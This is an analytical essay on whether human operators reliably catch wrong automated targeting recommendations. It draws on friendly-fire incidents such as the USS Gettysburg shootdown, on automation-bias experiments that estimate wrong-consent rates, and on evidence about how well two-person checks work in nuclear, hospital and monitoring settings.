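The Navy made a similar mistake in the Red Sea on December 22, 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The ship had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. The first missile destroyed a jet after its crew had ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship also targeted a third aircraft but did not fire at it.

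IFF was again part of the problem, this time because of a fault on the ship. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigation on several kinds of intermittent IFF failure aboard the cruiser. According to The Washington Times (2025), the shift had changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know the system was down. Link 16, the data network that shares the positions of ships and aircraft, had also failed for about three hours that evening. The jets appeared on the ship's displays as "unknown" instead of "friendly."

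An operator who knows the IFF equipment is broken can disregard a missing reply, because every aircraft will seem silent, but one who believes it works will treat the silence as a sign of an enemy. The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Observers on the cruiser also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, which made any remaining track look more suspicious.

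Unlike the crew of the isolated Patriot battery in 2003, the Gettysburg's crew had other evidence. The investigators found "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly, and judged that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup," the Navy's term for speaking up when a colleague is making a mistake. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the strike group.

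Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but according to Air Force Times, the watch officer whose actions the investigators examined gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. That delay was too long for a veto to protect against a missile the ship had already fired.

A Navy official told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships "across the board," and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis combat system. The published findings do not describe Aegis recommending an attack on the jets. The case therefore shows how a faulty sensor picture can mislead a whole crew, but not how often crews approve a wrong recommendation.

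### Three F-15s over Kuwait, 2026

The US lost three F-15E fighters in another incident during Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by the US military command for the Middle East, reported that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had mistakenly shot them down during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely.

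The better evidence suggests that a Kuwaiti fighter, rather than a Patriot battery, shot down three US F-15Es in Kuwait. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) recounts that three people familiar with the initial reports told the Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine had a similar report from its own sources, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). The phrase "air defenses" had suggested a missile battery to many readers, and New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported a general consensus that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible and compared the incident with the shootdowns of 2003.

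Neither government appears to have confirmed this. According to Air Data News' *F-15 fighter jet crashed over Kuwait under unclear circumstances*, both described the incident as still under investigation and had not named the aircraft or weapon. In September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that Congressional Research Service data listed all three jets as losses to friendly fire, which establishes the type of loss but not who fired. If a fighter pilot did, the incident is not a Patriot failure. Nobody can say whether a wrong recommendation played any part without knowing what the pilot saw or what the aircraft's systems indicated.

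The latest case is equally uncertain. On December 4, 2026, the pilot of a U.S. F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft," according to preliminary CENTCOM findings reported in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

### What remains classified

The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified, and so are the reports of the Army's boards of inquiry into both shootdowns of 2003. Hawley's team read documents from those boards, and his quotations from them are among the few parts outsiders can see. The Navy published a 152-page report on the Gettysburg but redacted many of its conclusions, the names of those responsible and any punishments. The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025, at the end of a standard two-year tour, and did not say publicly whether this was a penalty.

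Some of this secrecy is legitimate, because an enemy who knew exactly which flight profiles Patriot treats as hostile, or how its IFF fails, could exploit that knowledge. But a count of wrong recommendations, and of how many the crews refused, would reveal much less, and an outsider would need that count most to judge whether the operators were an effective check.

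## How often do people approve a wrong recommendation in experiments?

No public record shows how many wrong recommendations the Patriot crews refused, but an experimenter can decide when a machine will be wrong and count how often people follow it. Published rates range from less than 2 percent to about 80 percent, partly because the experiments measure different things. Few measure the wrong-consent rate, *q*, directly.

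Psychologists use the term automation bias for treating a machine's cue as a substitute for looking for and weighing other evidence. It can lead to a commission error, in which a person follows a machine's wrong directive without checking it or despite contrary evidence. For example, an operator might approve a recommended attack on a friendly jet without looking at the jet's speed. Automation bias can also lead to an omission error, in which a person misses an event because the machine did not signal it.

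### Gauges that were always right

One of the most direct measurements comes from a simulated flight task that 80 students performed on a desktop computer in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the task. The students had to follow a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that displayed messages about when and how to respond. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate.

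Across 100 events, the aid issued six wrong directives and failed to announce six other events. The students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or about 65 percent, although a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown that each one was wrong. Only one student resisted all six, and nearly a quarter followed every one.

The students with the aid also missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 percent), compared with 0.18 (3 percent) for those without it. Both groups faced the same events, so the difficulty of the events can't explain the difference, and the aid must have made people less watchful. Skitka could not make the same comparison for commission errors, because someone without an aid has no directive to follow.

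The group with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events where the aid worked and about 6 fewer right on the 12 where it failed. If people kept responding at the same rates, the benefit would disappear once the aid failed on about one event in five. An evaluator who saw only the overall scores would correctly conclude that the aid was useful, but would not learn that people followed most of its wrong directives.

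These students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82 percent of its directives were right when 94 percent were. The more they felt that the aid let them offload responsibility for the task, the more commission errors they tended to make (r = 0.66). It seems that people can know a machine makes mistakes and still leave the machine responsible for finding them.

### Did they look?

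A student who followed a wrong directive may never have checked the gauge, or may have checked it and believed the aid instead. Skitka tried to separate these explanations by removing the need to check the gauge. Seventy students read about a pilot who hears a bang and smells smoke. The flight computer recommends shutting down engine 1, but the gauges indicate that engine 2 is failing. Each student chose between the two 18 times and was told each time how reliable the computer and the gauges were.

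The students mostly followed the more reliable source, and they split about evenly when the two were equally reliable. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they don't look at other evidence, not because they look at it and discount it.

This inference is reasonable but indirect. The students in the second study had no joystick to operate and no time limit, and they were given the reliability of each source. The first study didn't record where its students were looking. The average also hid consistent differences between people, some of whom tended to favor the computer and others the gauges.

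Two other scenarios are closer to a decision to fire, because one source recommended acting and the other recommended doing nothing. In the first scenario, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear power plant. They chose to shut down the reactor a little over two-thirds of the time, whether the warning came from the computer or the gauges. This preference was stronger when failing to act could release radioactivity. In the second, 69 students imagined a possible engine fault in their car. They leaned toward stopping if the neighborhood was safe, but had no preference if it was dangerous.

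An operator who sees a supposed missile approaching is in a similar position to the plant supervisor, since the recommendation is to act and waiting could be deadly. A preference for action would make the operator more likely to approve a wrong recommendation. It would probably also raise *h*, the rate at which the operator, without a recommendation, mistakes friendly aircraft for targets, so it would not necessarily widen the gap between *q* and *h*. The car scenario suggests that a vivid sense of the harm from firing could counteract this preference.

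### A robot that guessed

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission in which participants had only their memories to rely on, whereas Skitka's students could have checked the aid against perfect instruments. Beforehand, the researchers showed participants pictures of children and of the devastation from a drone strike, and a robot warned them that it could make mistakes. At each of 12 destinations, they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds apiece, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participants answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

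| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 American adults online |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final accuracy when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot contradicted participants in the second experiment, they did worse than a coin toss. But the robot disagreed only half the time, and people almost never changed their answers when it agreed, so the average loss over a whole session was about half what the table suggests.

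The reversal rate is not the wrong-consent rate, because a robot that contradicts a mistaken person is right. The two can be separated roughly for Experiment 1 by assuming that first answers were just as accurate on the trials where the robot disagreed. Let *a* be the share of correct first answers that people gave up and *b* the share of wrong first answers that they corrected. Then

0.721*a* + 0.279*b* = 0.583 (all reversals)

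0.721(1 − *a*) + 0.279*b* = 0.538 (final accuracy),

which gives *a* ≈ 0.53 and *b* ≈ 0.72. People also kept 98.8 percent of the answers that the robot endorsed, including the wrong ones. Altogether, they followed its wrong advice at a rate of

0.721 × 0.53 + 0.279 × 0.988 ≈ 0.66.

Without advice, the same people were wrong 28 percent of the time. The robot's advice was random, so it was no more likely to be wrong on hard cases than on easy ones. The difficulty of the cases therefore explains none of the gap between 66 and 28 percent, which came entirely from the robot's influence.

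This estimate combines wrong advice to attack with wrong advice to hold fire. The rate for wrong advice to attack was probably lower, because people were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies. The 66 percent figure is also only rough, because the assumption of equal accuracy may be wrong. The same calculation for Experiment 2 implies that people gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones, which is the opposite of what Holbrook and colleagues found.

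Holbrook and colleagues say their task was not meant to resemble real military procedure. An air defense operator can usually look at a track again, while these participants could not recover the missing symbol. Uncertain people have good reason to take advice from a partner they believe is competent. Participants in the second experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, which was a mistake because they had no evidence for it.

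### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

Identifying aircraft is closer to an air defense operator's work. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether a pictured airplane belonged to their own military or an enemy's. An AI algorithm or a human analyst then offered an identification, which was right or wrong at random, and people changed their answers 23 percent of the time.

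That figure includes people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so it measures willingness to take advice rather than error. It varied a little with people's knowledge of AI and their skill at the task. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI would switch answers on its advice 20 percent of the time, those in the middle 25 percent and those with the most 16 percent. People who got every practice round right switched on AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got every round wrong.

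In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier trials, where people could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft's features, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 percent of the time and the civilians 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex. (The paper also gives lower figures, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, but these are shares of all the trials in which the AI contradicted someone, including those in which it was right.)

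Even the adjusted figures understate the wrong-consent rate, because they count only people who changed their answers. A cadet who mistakes a friendly airplane for an enemy, and then hears the AI agree, has nothing to change but would still approve the attack. The practice rounds give a rough idea of how much this matters. The cadets identified 77 percent of the practice airplanes correctly and the civilians 52 percent. Suppose that both groups did equally well in the main trials, that 8.3 and 18.2 percent are the rates at which they gave up correct answers, and that they kept every wrong answer the AI endorsed. Then

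cadets: *q* = 0.77 × 0.083 + 0.23 ≈ 0.29, with *h* = 0.23

civilians: *q* = 0.52 × 0.182 + 0.48 ≈ 0.57, with *h* = 0.48.

On these assumptions, the cadets would approve about half as many wrong recommendations as the civilians, mostly because they were better at recognizing airplanes rather than because they resisted the AI. For both groups, *q* would exceed *h* by less than 0.1, far less than in the drone experiment.

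This is the most favorable result for consent in the experimental literature, but Kahn and colleagues interpret it cautiously. The cadets were volunteers in an introductory course, not air defense operators, and the researchers could not show that military training caused the difference. The civilians had also taken the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source of the advice as extensively tested, while the description made little difference to the civilians. The cadets' response is sensible if the description is true. But Patriot crews in 2003 had not heard about the tests in which their system misclassified tracks, so a crew that reasoned as the cadets did would have trusted it too much.

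### People also reject good advice

Many people have the opposite problem, called algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than their own judgment. When the AI contradicted the West Point cadets, they rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent. The civilians rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, so whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice did not help them accept correct advice.

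Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes as a fatal example, saying that the Aegis combat system identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this. The official investigation supports the claim that Aegis had accurate data on the aircraft's climb, but not that it had identified the aircraft to the crew as an airliner.

The broadest evidence on how often people accept wrong advice and reject correct advice comes from *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which reanalyzed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during a colonoscopy and detecting faked videos. The AI was right 77 percent of the time. People who were right kept their answer 80 percent of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted them, but people who were wrong adopted the AI's correct answer only 34 percent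 of the time.

A low rate of following wrong advice is therefore not enough to show good judgment, because someone who ignores all advice never follows bad advice. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell good advice from bad from their general willingness to take advice. The usual measure of ability is

*d*′ = *z*(share of right advice followed) − *z*(share of wrong advice followed),

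where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A *d*′ of zero means that people follow right and wrong advice equally often. Rates of 34 and 20 percent give a *d*′ of about 0.43, which is low.

A recent chatbot experiment produced almost the same *d*′, although its participants behaved very differently. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied what they call cognitive surrender, in which people accept an AI's answer in place of their own reasoning. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), participants solved reasoning problems and could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly programmed to give either the correct answer or a confident wrong one. Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that once people had opened the chat, they followed correct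 advice over 90 percent of the time and wrong advice about 80 percent of the time. Rates of 90 and 80 percent give a *d*′ of 0.44.

The two sets of rates are not strictly comparable. Berger and colleagues counted only cases in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, while Shaw and Nave's participants had chosen to ask for help and were probably unsure. Still, the comparison shows that the rate of following wrong advice can rise from 20 to 80 percent with almost no change in people's ability to recognize bad advice. A commander could lower the wrong-consent rate by making operators more reluctant to fire, but they would then also refuse more correct recommendations.

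### Shared difficulty without any influence

Skitka's omission errors and the random robot both show a machine's influence on people. Berger and colleagues' data point to the other source of dependence, which is that some cases are hard for both people and machines. They simulated a procedure in which a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled each disagreement between the AI and the first person. The second person erred in 29 percent of the disagreements where the AI was right and 53 percent of those where it was wrong, even though the first person had got the latter cases right.

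Seeing the AI's answer made a much smaller difference. Based on Berger and colleagues' estimates, wrong advice lowered people's accuracy by about 5 percentage points compared with no advice, and right advice raised it by about the same amount. So in these tasks, people made many of the same mistakes as the AI even without its advice. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's model of programs that fail on the same difficult inputs, and suggests that deference to the machine is sometimes the smaller part of the problem.

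In Skitka's task, by contrast, the gauges were easy to read, so the students would have noticed nearly all the unannounced events if they had been watching. A misidentified aircraft could be like either case. If the display clearly shows a speed that no missile could have, the main danger is that the operator won't look. But an operator who looks carefully may still be wrong if the radar has produced a convincing false track.

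### What the averages say about human-AI teams

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated and continually updated meta-analysis, combined 1,955 comparisons and found that people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized benefit. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations. An earlier meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), found the same pattern, mostly with older kinds of AI. Results varied widely between experiments.

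Defenders of consent can cite the first result and critics the second, but neither measures how many wrong recommendations people catch. Most of the experiments score overall performance, which combines the errors people prevent with the good advice they reject. In semi-automatic mode, an operator can only block attacks that the software recommends, so even a very poor operator can't cause more wrong attacks than the software would alone. If a human-machine team does worse than the software alone, it must be because the operator rejects correct recommendations and lets real missiles through. A commander might accept that risk to protect friendly aircraft, and an average score can't show whether that is the right choice.

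### Agreement that proves nothing

People seem to find a machine's advice more convincing when several sources appear to support it. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's overall advice, while others also saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and its specifications. When the two assessments agreed, seeing them made people more likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong, even though the researchers had designed the task so that agreement did not indicate whether the AI was right. Seeing assessments that disagreed did not change people's decisions.

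*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes teams that answered questions with AI help. They were more resistant to wrong advice than the people in any of the other experiments. When they had started with the right answer, wrong advice misled them in only 1.7 percent of cases, but that rate rose above 10 percent when several AIs agreed on a wrong answer.

A weapon console can easily present one fault as several pieces of evidence. In the Tornado shootdown, the software had already used both the flight profile and the missing IFF reply to classify the jet. An operator who saw "missile profile," "no IFF reply" and "hostile" on separate lines might count three reasons to fire when there were only two.

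### Why the rates differ so much

The experiments differ in whether people had to commit to an answer before they saw the machine's.

| Experiment | Own answer first? | What people could check | How often wrong advice prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | No | The reasoning problem itself | About 80% |
| Skitka | No | Accurate gauges and a map | 65% |
| Holbrook and colleagues, Experiment 1 | Yes | Only their memory | About 53% |
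| Berger and colleagues | Yes | Images, videos or text | 20% |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | Yes | A guide to aircraft features | 8.3% |
| *AI, Take the Wheel* | Yes | Their own knowledge | 1.7% |

The rates are lower where people answered first, partly because of how the researchers counted. In most of these experiments, they counted only people who started with the right answer and then gave it up. This leaves out people who made the machine's mistake on their own, whom *q* has to include. Answering first may also help people resist a wrong recommendation, but the tasks differ in too many other ways for the table to prove it. The drone experiment shows that answering first gives little protection when people have no way to check.

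A Patriot operator usually sees the software's classification with the track or before it, and has other tasks to do. Skitka's experiment most closely matches these conditions, though it is among the oldest and its participants were undergraduates.

### From students to air defense crews

Students who take part in these experiments for course credit may have little reason to be careful, while a soldier who fires at a friendly jet may kill someone. Paying people for accuracy is a weak substitute for that responsibility, but it partly tests whether carelessness explains the results. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment that deliberately used a model that was usually wrong. Payment raised people's accuracy from 9 to 16 percent, still well below the 27 percent they achieved without the AI. Carelessness was therefore part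 of the problem, but probably not most of it.

Higher stakes don't necessarily make people more skeptical. In combat, failing to stop an incoming missile can kill the operator's whole unit, and Skitka's imaginary plant supervisors were most inclined to act when doing nothing was dangerous. Holbrook and colleagues' participants said they took the task seriously and were reluctant to reverse an identification of civilians, but they still deferred to the robot more often than not.

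Expertise probably helps more, but not always. The cadets did much better than the civilians. But Berger and colleagues' datasets included dermatologists and doctors with at least five years of colonoscopy experience, and the same tendencies appeared in every dataset. Training helps only if it teaches people to recognize the machine's mistakes. Patriot crews before 2003 had far more training than any student in these experiments, but that training taught them to trust the system.

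The experiments' unrealistically high error rates are a harder objection to dismiss. Skitka's aid failed on 12 events in 100, Holbrook and colleagues' robot was wrong half the time, and the AI in Berger and colleagues' datasets was wrong 23 percent of the time. Researchers need frequent errors to collect enough data in an hour, but a crew might go through years of drills without seeing a false alarm. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If this holds for weapons, experiments may understate how often a crew would approve a wrong recommendation from a system that has nearly always been right.

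However, a crew's experience of error depends on the share of alarms that are false, and even accurate software can produce mostly false alarms when friendly traffic is heavy and missiles are rare. After a month of false alarms, a crew may refuse nearly every recommendation to fire, including the first one against a real missile. The same operators with the same console could therefore approve wrong recommendations often at the start of a war and rarely a few weeks later.

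## Does a second person make the check independent?

The military requires two people for nuclear weapons, and many hospitals require two nurses for dangerous drugs. A similar rule could help when one operator approves too many wrong recommendations, but only if the second person catches errors that the first one misses. In experiments, pairs have caught fewer errors than two independent people would, and sometimes no more than one person alone.

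### What the nuclear rule is for

The Department of Defense's *Security Policy for Protecting Nuclear Weapons* (1988) prohibits lone individuals from having access to a nuclear weapon. At least two authorized people must be present for any task that could give someone access. Each must be able to detect "incorrect or unauthorized procedures" in that task and stand where they can do so. The directive's stated aim is to protect the weapons from theft, sabotage, unauthorized use and accidental damage. In missile silos, the equipment also enforces the rule. According to President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, a launch requires two keys that are too far apart for one person to turn in the time allowed.

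The US Air Force now claims less for the rule than it once did. *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) said the rule was designed to ensure that a lone individual "cannot perform" an incorrect or unauthorized act. *DAFI91-101* (2020) says only that it should "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act.

Under these rules, an "incorrect act" is one that departs from the procedure for the task, so an attack on the wrong target does not necessarily count. A colleague who knows the procedure can see when a technician connects the wrong cable. But two officers who carry out a valid launch order based on a false warning have made no procedural error. The current policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), has four standards, which cover accidents, inadvertent launches, deliberate launches without proper orders, and unauthorized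 access. None of them addresses whether a proper order rests on correct information. The Air Force's 2020 instruction specifies that, for safety design, targeting data from national command channels is "considered valid upon receipt."

The two-person rule was therefore never meant to catch an error that both people are shown. Its requirement that each person be able to detect the error is still worth copying. For target identification, both people would need enough evidence and training to recognize a friendly aircraft that the software has labeled hostile. Training them only to notice when someone presses the wrong button would not meet that requirement.

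### Pilots and co-pilots

Skitka tested whether a second person reduces automation bias, using the simulated flight task from the experiment with the fallible aid. This time 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. Over four flights, the aid again issued six wrong directives and missed six other events, while the gauges and map always showed the correct answer.

In each pair, the pilot followed the moving target and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped monitor the screen while working through 75 two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for duties such as navigation and radio calls. The experimenters told both students that they were responsible for monitoring.

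Skitka also varied the training and added the word "Verify" to the aid's directives for half the participants.

| Training | What the students heard | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | They could check directives against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| Verification | They must check every directive | 3.31 |
| Automation bias | They must check every directive, and people tend to rely too much on such aids, which leads to omission and commission errors | 2.59 |

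Across all conditions, the participants followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong directives. A second person made no significant difference, and neither did the "Verify" prompt or the order to verify. Only the training about automation bias made a significant difference, cutting commission errors by about a third compared with normal training. None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

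Skitka gives no separate averages for pairs and individuals, but a rough calculation shows what the result rules out. Suppose one person follows 54 percent of wrong directives, the overall average. If a pair followed a wrong directive only when both members independently failed to notice the error, it would follow

0.54 × 0.54 ≈ 0.29,

or about 1.8 out of six. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment would almost certainly have detected such a large improvement. It could easily have missed a benefit of half an error per session. So the pairs were nowhere near independent, though the second person may have helped a little.

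The most obvious limit on this result is that the co-pilot also had to solve multiplication problems, and might have noticed more without them. But the second member of a real crew, such as Patriot's tactical control assistant, usually has other work too.

The co-pilot also had no button. If the co-pilot said nothing, the pilot's response went through, so the co-pilot's role was closer to a veto than a required consent. Two people who must each turn a key might do better, but Skitka did not test that arrangement. Skitka also did not record whether co-pilots missed the errors or noticed them and kept quiet.

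The training result is encouraging because a short explanation takes little time, and it worked where an order to verify did not. But the students who received it still followed 43 percent of the wrong directives. They may also have become more reluctant to follow any directive, including correct ones. Skitka reports no figures that would show whether this happened, and an air defense commander would need them before adopting the training.

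### People check less when they share the task

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, measured it by recording how often people checked an automated system. Their 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant. On each of 144 occasions, the automation reported the state of a reaction chamber, and a participant could click on two readings to verify the report. Some participants were solely responsible for checking, while others believed that they shared the task with a partner at the next desk and that only the team's performance would count. A partition separated the partners, and they could not talk.

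People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 reports, while those with a partner checked 85. The gap grew over the session. Together, the two partners checked 125 different reports, which was not significantly more than one person checked alone.

A person working alone left about 32 of the 144 reports unchecked, and a pair left 19. If both members of the pair had worked as hard as someone alone, and their lapses had been independent, they would both have skipped only about 7, since (32/144)² × 144 ≈ 7. The second person probably helped, and a larger experiment might have confirmed it, but loafing removed about half the benefit. The automation never failed during the experiment, so these figures measure how often people checked the reports rather than how many errors they caught.

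*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two further experiments, which measured how many errors people caught. People who monitored in pairs and expected only their team's result to count found 25 percent fewer automation failures than people working alone, and their teams did no better than one person. Pairs who expected feedback on their individual performance checked about as carefully as people working alone, and their teams did better than individuals.

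A loss of 25 percent doesn't always cancel the benefit of a second person. If someone alone finds 60 percent of failures and loafing reduces this to 45 percent, two such people with independent lapses will find

1 − 0.55² ≈ 0.70,

which is still an improvement. But if someone alone finds 90 percent, loafing reduces this to 67.5 percent, and the pair finds only 89 percent. Loafing is most likely to make the second person useless when the individuals are good, because there are few missed errors left for a partner to catch.

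An operator who approves a recommendation is already sharing the work with the software, so some of this loafing may occur before a second person joins. Pinker, in *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off?*, describes a later experiment in which Cymek's team had people look for defects. Those working alone found an average of 4.2 defects out of five, and those who thought a robot was assisting them found 3.2. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* reports that the session lasted about 90 minutes. Linda Onnasch, one of the researchers, expected motivation to fall much more in longer, routine shifts with little feedback, as in most air defense duty.

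Cymek also told Pinker that radiologists reading mammograms slack off when they know a colleague has already checked the image. An officer who sees that the operator has approved a target is in much the same position.

### Double checks in hospitals

Medicine has the most evidence on second checkers in real work. In an independent double check, two nurses separately verify details such as the drug, the dose and the patient. In a primed check, one nurse tells the other what to expect, for instance by naming the drug.

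Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital in Sydney. Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of those doses, with no details shared beforehand. The nurses made an independent check for 36 of them (1 percent) and a primed check, in which they did share details, for 92.5 percent.

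There were 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 doses that nurses should have double-checked but didn't. An error was any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. The comparison is not very strong, because only 231 doses went without a full double check and nurses may have skipped it when a dose seemed simple. But it gives no reason to think that primed checks prevented many errors.

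Errors were less likely when nurses asked for a double check that was optional. Perhaps they asked when they were unsure, and so gave their colleague a real question to answer. Similarly, an operator who chooses to call headquarters about a strange track may find the call more useful than one who must ask for approval every time.

The best test of independent checks is a randomized trial from 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals prepared and gave drugs in a simulation with planted errors. Single checks caught 66.3 percent of the errors and independent double checks caught 77.7 percent.

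If the two nurses' misses had been independent, and each had missed 33.7 percent, they would both have missed

0.337 × 0.337 ≈ 0.11,

and so caught 89 percent. In fact they missed 22 percent, so the second check delivered about half of the expected benefit. By the same assumption, the second nurse missed about 66 percent of the errors that got past the first. That is almost exactly what THERP's formula for high dependence predicts, even though these nurses were supposed to be checking separately.

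The average combines very different results for experienced and less experienced nurses. Experienced nurses caught 63.2 percent of errors with single checks and 82.5 percent with double checks. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73.0 percent with single checks and 67.0 percent with double checks, a difference that could be due to chance. The less experienced nurses also loafed more, catching 26 percent more errors when checking alone than as the first of two checkers. Someone who knows that a colleague will check next may relax even before there is a result to copy.

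This matters for Patriot because, as Hawley reported, the Army tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. The percentages for nurses catching planted dosing errors won't carry over to soldiers catching misidentified jets. But a commander should not assume that a second novice makes up for the inexperience of the first.

In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), 33 percent of nurse pairs who double-checked caught a planted error, compared with 9 percent in the single-check group. The second person helped a great deal, but two-thirds of the pairs still missed the error. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to identify misrouted trains in a simulated rail control room. Pairs who checked independently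 were more accurate than pairs who checked together.

Two-person checks are common, but there is little evidence on how well they work. A review of hospital research, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found only three good studies, one of which showed a significant reduction in errors. In *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023) searched for quantitative studies in high-risk industries outside healthcare and found nine.

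Hospitals may keep double checks partly for reasons other than catching errors. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* notes that many healthcare workers see sharing responsibility as the main purpose. That purpose is legitimate, but it can make people less likely to catch errors if each feels only half responsible.

### Shared evidence and reduced effort

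A second person can miss an error because they don't look carefully, or because looking carefully would not reveal it. The experiments by Skitka and Cymek mostly concern the first cause, since the information needed to find each error was on the screen.

Lean Blog's *The Independent Double Check and the Risk of Human Error* (2026) gives a hospital example of how shared evidence can keep a careful checker from catching an error. A nurse scanned two correct vials, then mixed up the drugs while drawing them into syringes. The colleague who co-signed could only read a label, which did not match what was in the syringe, so even a careful reading would not have revealed the swap.

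Some invented numbers show how the two problems combine. Suppose that in 20 of every 100 wrong recommendations, the sensor picture is misleading enough to fool anyone who examines it. In the other 80, anyone who examines the track will see the mistake, but each person does so only 60 percent of the time and otherwise approves. One person will approve

20 + 80 × 0.4 = 52

of the 100. If two people must both approve and their lapses are independent, the number falls to 20 + 80 × 0.4² ≈ 33. The table adds the effect of loafing, using Cymek's figure of 25 percent, and of perfect effort.

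| People who see the same picture | Wrong recommendations approved, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One, who examines 60% of tracks | 52 |
| Two, who loaf and each examine 45% | 44 |
| Two, who each examine 60% | 33 |
| Two, who examine every track | 20 |
| Ten, who examine every track | 20 |

Individual feedback, better training or a stricter commander could reduce a crew's errors from 44 to 33, or even close to 20, but not below 20, because the remaining errors do not come from a lack of effort. Those 20 are the common-cause share in the beta-factor model, and only evidence from outside the shared picture can reduce them.

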